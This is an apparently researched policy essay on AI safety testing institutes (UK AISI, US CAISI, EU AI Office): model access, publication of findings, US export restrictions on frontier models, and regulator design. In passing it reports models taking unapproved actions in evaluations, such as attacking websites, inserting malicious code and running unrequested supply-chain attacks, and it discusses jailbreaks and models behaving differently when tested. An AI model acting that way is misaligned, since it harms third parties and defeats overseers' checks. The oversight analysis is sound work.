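The British government's December 2025 announcement of AISI's first trends report is the best evidence that test results have been published in a way that is gentle on companies. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The department did not name the companies with the weakest protection, and it emphasised that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between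 model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

A hospital choosing between two chatbots couldn't use the finding that one was easier to abuse without knowing which one. Companies may have insisted on anonymity as a condition of access, AISI may have offered it, or ministers may have wanted good news about an industry they were trying to attract. The public can't tell which, because the rules on publication are secret. AISI has named companies in more recent work, so any agreement it has doesn't require anonymity in every case.

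CAISI's difficulty with publication seems to come from the White House. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally but might no longer be able to share its findings with the public. OpenAI probably didn't seek this restriction, since it had called for CAISI to be strengthened a week earlier. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. This may benefit a developer with a weak model, but a legal right to test every model would not solve the problem, because a president who can tell CAISI not to publish could still do so.

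### AISI's critical results

The most serious worry is that a company would withdraw access from a tester that embarrassed it, and AISI has given companies several reasons to do so.

In August AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code, according to the Greek outlet Reporter. On 28 September it published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In more than a quarter of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of the test, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In October AISI published an investigation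 into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. AISI describes that episode as its own incident, so the publication was potentially embarrassing for both the institute and Anthropic.

An institute that was afraid of these companies would probably have published less, or left out the names. But self-censorship is hard to detect because a finding that AISI softened or dropped would leave no public trace. To detect it, someone with access to AISI's confidential reports would have to compare them with what it published. AISI has published some harsh findings, which makes widespread self-censorship less likely, but it could still have softened or dropped findings about a particular model.

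### How AISI lost access in September and regained it in October

The dispute over AISI's access began in June, when Washington started to control who could use the most powerful American models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody the next day. On 26 June it said the government would let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

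Two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July, lists of partners for such models needed government approval, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported, though a White House official insisted that companies took part voluntarily.

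The head of South Korea's AI safety institute told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that delegates from national institutes meeting in Seoul had asked for Washington to give them earlier notice of any similar action. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned in the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to technologies "at the whim of its partners".

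On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners and did not give it to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

De Zoete explained the omission in a letter to Byrne. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra. The letter does not give Anthropic's reason for the restriction. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, so perhaps the company told AISI about the restriction but not the reason for it.

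On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety.

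A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy makes some sense for a model that is very good at hacking, since it may find weaknesses in American government software that take weeks to repair. Securing American systems is a weaker reason to delay tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The policy can't have been a complete ban on foreign testing, because AISI had just tested Astra. Either American officials had finished reviewing Astra first or they had applied the policy inconsistently.

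Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that *The Telegraph* credited his lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. He did not list every model, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

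### Was AISI punished for its findings?

Most of the evidence suggests that neither Anthropic nor the White House was retaliating when AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in September, and there is no published claim that they were. The timing might look suspicious because AISI had criticised Anthropic's models in August.

Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had published nothing comparable. OpenAI's models had also done badly in August, yet AISI tested Astra before its release. The same White House office had restricted GPT-5.6 in June, well before AISI announced its findings. AISI regained access two weeks after it published some of its most damaging results on an OpenAI model.

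It is less clear how much choice Anthropic had. Mint reported that the company was apparently following the White House's request. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and quoted British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The government had cut off Anthropic's two best models in June, so the company could have been cautious without a specific instruction.

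The dispute is therefore weak evidence that companies punish critical testers but strong evidence that AISI depends on the US government. That dependence could also bias AISI. Suppose AISI found that a model cleared by American officials would help a biology student make a dangerous pathogen. Publishing the result would embarrass the government that decides whether AISI sees the next model. British ministers might prefer to raise the finding privately, and the public would have no way of knowing that they had. AISI's results on Astra appeared while its access was still in doubt, which suggests that it resisted such pressure at least once, though those results criticised OpenAI and not the White House.

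### How the EU fared with Mythos

The European Commission had even more trouble getting access than the UK did, although the EU had a law and the UK did not. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, but on 11 May Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that meetings with the company had not yet led to any concrete discussion of access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. The Commission's enforcement powers would not take effect for almost three months, so it could only negotiate and embarrass Anthropic in public.

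In late May, Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. This started months of argument over what kind of access ENISA would get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission, as Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in June. The White House had already opposed a plan to let about 70 more companies use the model. It cited security, and officials reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve those companies without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Lutnick's order then stopped all foreign access for a time.

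The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, but ENISA still could not use Mythos 5.1. The agency had received OpenAI's most advanced models earlier, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

By then the AI Office had had the power to demand access for more than five weeks. That may have strengthened the Commission's position, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not announced any formal evaluation of a model. Access also went to an agency that helps defend Europe's networks, not to the office that enforces the AI Act. AISI had tested the original Mythos in April without any legal power. Its staff and existing relationship with Anthropic evidently did more to secure access that month than the AI Act, which was not yet being enforced.

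### What a legal right of access would change

The British government still relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. On 1 December, Downing Street announced that Burnham was offering the companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, but they can decline. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access either.

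The existing European law and the main proposals would give testers access at different times:

| Law or proposal | Who gets access | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The AI Office or experts it appoints | When other information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
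| Commons committee | Independent evaluators, when the regulator requires them | Before release of a designated high-risk system, and after a material change | The regulator could delay or prohibit release |
| British Cyber Bill clause | Officials | After an incident, on Miller's account | Sanctions, on Smith's account |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release, for 30 days or at most 60 | The developer could not lawfully release the model |

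A legal right of access would help most where a company chooses what its testers see. The EU AI Office can name the model it wants to evaluate, so it doesn't have to accept the version a provider would prefer to show. A company that disliked its last report would also have to keep cooperating or pay a fine. A law could also let testers publish whatever they like after the developer has had, for example, two weeks to correct errors and fix dangerous flaws.

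The European power does less to secure time for testing. The Act lets providers launch a model before it is evaluated, so the Office may begin its tests after millions of people have started using it. The American bill guarantees testers a month. AISI's voluntary arrangements may sometimes provide as much, but outsiders cannot check.

Compulsion could also make companies less forthcoming. De Zoete says AISI talks with its industry partners daily, and Narayan credits close collaboration with helping both sides share information about risks. An engineer who expects an answer to be used in a prosecution will talk to the company's lawyers first. The EU has tried to avoid this by starting with informal dialogue and keeping its formal powers in reserve. A British law could work the same way, leaving AISI's voluntary arrangements in place while a regulator could demand what a company refused to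 provide.

### Where a legal right would not be enough

*Foreign developers* may receive conflicting instructions. If Parliament had given AISI a right in 2025 to test every frontier model before its sale in Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI could have cited that law as a respectable reason to decline when the White House asked them to withhold their new models in September 2026. But a binding order like Lutnick's would have forced them to break American law, break British law, or stay out of the British market until Washington lifted the order. Most companies would stay out, and neither British customers nor the testers would get the model until then.

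A law based on sales also misses *models that nobody sells in the country*. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the imagined British law would not have covered it. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to models on the European market, and almost all of Mythos's first users were American. A developer may also use its most capable model internally for months before offering it to anyone. American law could reach these models far more easily, because most of the leading developers are there. British and European testers might then learn about them only from what CAISI or the NSA chose to share.

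Security is a fair reason for a developer or a government to hesitate over giving testers a model's weights. If five governments each keep a copy, thieves have five more places to steal it from. Testers can avoid this by using the model on the developer's servers, but then the developer may be able to see their questions and train the next version to pass. One compromise would be a secure facility that the developer and the tester both inspect, where the weights stay under guard and the developer cannot read the test records. Building one would take time and money, and the tester would also have to show that it could contain the model. The incident with Mythos 5 gives developers a reason to ask AISI about containment.

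The law may also grant *access that is too shallow*. A tester who can only type questions into the public version can't switch off the model's refusals to find out what it knows. If the developer limits how many questions the tester can ask each hour, an automated search for jailbreaks may be too small to find one. Without records of the model's reasoning, the tester may not notice that the model recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Article 92 of the AI Act goes further than most proposals because it mentions source code and other technical means. The Commons committee's phrase "meaningful access" would need a similar list, covering versions without safeguards, reasoning records, a minimum volume of use and a minimum number of days, because a developer could otherwise comply by giving testers a login just before launch.

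## Should the body that tests models also set and enforce the standard?

A law that lets officials demand access to a model has to say which officials. Parliament or Congress could give the power to the testing institute, to a separate regulator that the institute advises, to a security agency, or to a new office inside a ministry. The choice affects how freely developers talk to testers, how quickly anyone can act on a bad result, and how easily a minister can tell the body to be lenient with the industry or to target one company. Political control is a practical concern because in June 2026 the US government forced a commercial model off the market for nineteen days without publishing its reasons.

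### Four places to put the power

The simplest arrangement is to let the testers enforce the standard. If AISI's staff got past a model's refusals on pathogens, they could quickly order the developer to fix the safeguards without convincing anyone else. ControlAI's 2025 plan for Britain, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, takes this approach. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general tasks. The main objection is that developers might become guarded with testers who could punish them.

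The Commons committee would instead keep AISI as an adviser to a separate regulator. AISI could continue to work informally with developers, and the regulator would review AISI's findings before blocking a company's launch. But the regulator would act more slowly than a single body would, and it would need its own experts.

Security agencies know things that civilian testers don't, such as how foreign intelligence services break into companies. That is the best reason for the American AI Security Act to give its reviews to the NSA. The drawback is secrecy. CAISI used to share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Hatheway (2026) argued in *White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review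 run by intelligence officials and influenced by the companies would be no better than relying on the companies' executives. The administration has moved towards the security agencies anyway. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

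The November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would put an office inside the Commerce Department. An existing department can supply lawyers, a budget and legal authority from the first day, and its secretary answers to Congress. But the secretary also promotes American business and can give the office orders.

### ControlAI's plan for AISI

ControlAI would turn AISI into a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with three kinds of licence:

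- **Training licence.** Anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's Act, would have to submit detailed plans for reducing its risks and shutting it down.
- **Compute licence.** Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- **Application licence.** Companies building products on a licensed model would need approval, which would be automatic unless they significantly increased its capabilities.

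AISI would also enforce four bans, which would apply even to models below the thresholds. Nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence, a system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities, a system that escapes its designated environment, or an AI that improves or develops other AI systems. An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would define the thresholds and could order shutdowns.

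One organisation would then test models, set the standard and enforce it. The July attack on Hugging Face would have broken the ban on escapes, whatever OpenAI had written in its own framework. But the ban would not have covered how to build a secure sandbox, so AISI would have had to specify that in the conditions of a training licence.

The plan would also give AISI a lot of work that has little to do with testing models. AISI would have to license data centres that reach 10^17 operations per second, which takes about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, a data centre of that size would need more than three years to train a model large enough to require a training licence, so many of the licensed facilities would be fairly ordinary.

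The ban on AI that develops AI would be harder to enforce, because leading companies already work this way. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. AISI would have to stop a large part of what these companies do every day or grant them exceptions. Either way, it would be in constant dispute with the companies whose models it wants to study.

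### Would developers tell a regulator less?

When the UK government founded AISI, its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Developers at that time had no clear channel for sharing information with government, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could share with each other. The paper suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary". That role would be difficult for a body that can fine companies, but the paper gives no evidence that developers would refuse to talk to one.

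The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. It concludes that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

Aviation offers some support for this worry. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns. Removing names would work badly for frontier AI, because with about five leading developers an official could usually guess the company.

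The US Food and Drug Administration judges a drug company's evidence and can also refuse or withdraw approval, yet companies hand over enormous amounts of trial data because they can't sell the drug otherwise. An AI regulator could similarly require test results, records of a model's reasoning or a version of the model without safeguards. But no law can make an engineer mention an odd result that nobody thought to ask about, and the threat of a fine would probably discourage that kind of disclosure most.

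Anthropic's behaviour in June 2026 suggests that pressure can also lead developers to share more. After the government forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. But the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The next outside researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards will know that reporting it could end hundreds of millions of people's access to the model, and so might tell only the developer.

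Testing and enforcement also require different habits. A researcher tries new attacks, publishes tentative results and corrects them later, while an enforcer has to treat companies alike and defend past decisions in court. An institute that had licensed a model would also have a reason to doubt later evidence of danger, because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake.

### What separation costs

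Suppose AISI finds on day 20 of a 30-day review that testers can get past a model's refusals in an afternoon. Before issuing an order, a separate regulator would have to study the report, ask its own experts whether the test was fair and give the company time to reply. If each step took a week, the order would come on day 41, 11 days after the review had ended. The regulator could save some of this time by having its staff observe the tests from the start.

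Duplicated expertise is probably the larger drawback. A regulator that simply accepts AISI's results adds delay without adding a second opinion. To hire even fifteen people who could challenge those results, it would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, and perhaps from AISI itself. Borrowing AISI's testers for individual cases would be cheaper, but developers would then know that the person testing their model might later build a case against them.

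Separation also does little to protect developers if the enforcer can ignore the testers. In the United States, CAISI tests models, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls. BIS did not need a finding from CAISI before issuing its order against Fable 5. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Atlantic Council proposes allowing BIS to restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. CAISI has not published its own account, but if Anthropic describes its view correctly, that rule would probably have prevented or narrowed the order.

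This favours keeping Britain's AISI separate from the regulator, as long as the law gives the regulator a deadline to act on AISI's findings or explain why it won't. The EU AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, so splitting it would probably do more harm than good.

### How ministers redirected both institutes

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities on which the team had "always focussed". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. But the 2023 founding paper had named societal impacts, including biased outputs and effects on democracy, as one of four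 areas for early tests. Kyle also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

A small institute can't test for everything, which is a reasonable argument for the narrower remit. But Kyle didn't need a vote in Parliament to make the change, and a successor could narrow the institute's work again without one.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the same year, dropping "Safety" from its title. Officials intervened more directly in 2026. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times article. In May, White House officials had also instructed CAISI to remove its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White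 House postpones executive order on AI*, noted that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

If CAISI became a regulator without stronger legal protection, officials could give it similar instructions about a safeguard standard. They could ask it to shorten a test, drop a subject or leave a favoured company alone.

### The models that Washington held back

The US government restricted three models that June, by order in two cases and by request in the third.

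| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Barred access by foreign nationals | Barred access by foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to limit release to approved partners |
| Authority | Export control law | Export control law | None; OpenAI agreed |
| How long | 12 June to 1 July | 12 to 26 June for selected US organisations, longer for others | About two weeks, until 9 July |
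| Reason the government gave | None in the order | None in the order | Security concerns |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, and only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence from his department before giving any foreign national access. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He did not explain why the restrictions were needed. The Atlantic Council says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, which helps explain why it switched off both models for everyone.

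Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request that the model read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

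The pressure led Anthropic to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts users' harmless programming work more often.

*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the model went on general release, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". But rivals can't learn from those talks what the government expects of them.

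The administration describes its role inconsistently. Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). About a week later, a White House official said of OpenAI's model that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Both statements could be legally correct, because Anthropic was under an order and OpenAI was not. But in practice, both companies waited for the government before offering their models to the public.

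ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria is therefore fair for all three models. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Would a published standard have restrained officials?

Whether a published standard would have justified Lutnick's order depends on how it treated minor jailbreaks. Anthropic says government testers, AISI and others attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its launch and did not find a universal jailbreak. If the standard had failed models only for universal jailbreaks, Fable 5 would have passed, and Lutnick would have had to explain overriding the result. A rule against any bypass would have justified the order, but Anthropic argues that every frontier model would fail such a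 rule.

A useful standard would need to specify how bad a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two measures. But it took little more than a simple request, so it might well score high on the other two. With such a scale, officials and the company could still have disagreed about the overall result, but they would have been debating four defined measures.

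National security is not a good reason to hide the thresholds. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules have long included public technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly announce which hacking abilities trigger a review without revealing their test questions.

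Publication would not be enough if officials could use a different law. Trump's order of 2 June expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export control law. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill address this by letting only one department act against a model on safety grounds. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises Anthropic's version for making intervention too difficult. That is a reasonable objection to the very high threshold, but a much weaker one to naming a single department.

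Informal requests are harder to control. A company that had passed a published test could refuse such a request more confidently, but it might still worry about its other dealings with the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court over it. One principle proposed by The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit that De Mooy advises, is to keep security reviews separate from the government's leverage over a company in unrelated matters. That is a good rule, but a court would struggle to enforce it when officials make requests informally, such as by phone.

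### Protections against political direction

Fixed terms make it harder to remove the head of a regulator for an unwelcome decision. The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes moving the institute out of the Commerce Department and putting commissioners with staggered terms in charge. On a five-member commission, neither party could hold more than three seats. How well fixed terms protect commissioners depends on the limits on dismissal. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure, before their terms ended.

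*Confirmation by the legislature* gives a regulator's head some support outside the government. ControlAI would have the Senate confirm its American commissioners, but its British plan has no equivalent. Britain could copy the rule for its Office for Budget Responsibility, whose chair the chancellor can appoint or dismiss only with the consent of a Commons committee. Confirmation can't make a president fill a vacancy, though, and CAISI had no permanent head for months this year.

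Published reasons would probably have helped most in June. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model in public use. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after thirty days unless the government produced new evidence. The expiry date would have made no difference to Fable 5, because the government lifted the controls after eighteen days. But officials would have had to set out their evidence in the written finding by the end of the first weekend.

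*Appeal to a court* is useful only if the court rules quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, the whole suspension could have ended before a judge ruled on it. ARI's blueprint would have required the government to go to court within 72 hours, by the evening of Monday 15 June, and present substantial evidence of severe harm. Verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak would probably not have been enough.

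Courts mostly help companies that think a regulator has been too strict. If a minister quietly told the regulator to accept a model with weak refusals of requests about pathogens, the developer would have no reason to sue, and the public might not know that anything had changed.

An expert panel could help in that situation. The EU's Scientific Panel can already warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but the Commission selects its members and decides how to respond to its warnings. The panel would be a stronger check if it published its warnings, without the details an attacker could use, and if officials had to answer in writing within, say, two weeks. The scientific advisers ControlAI proposes would have no such power, because they would report to the board that decides whether to act.
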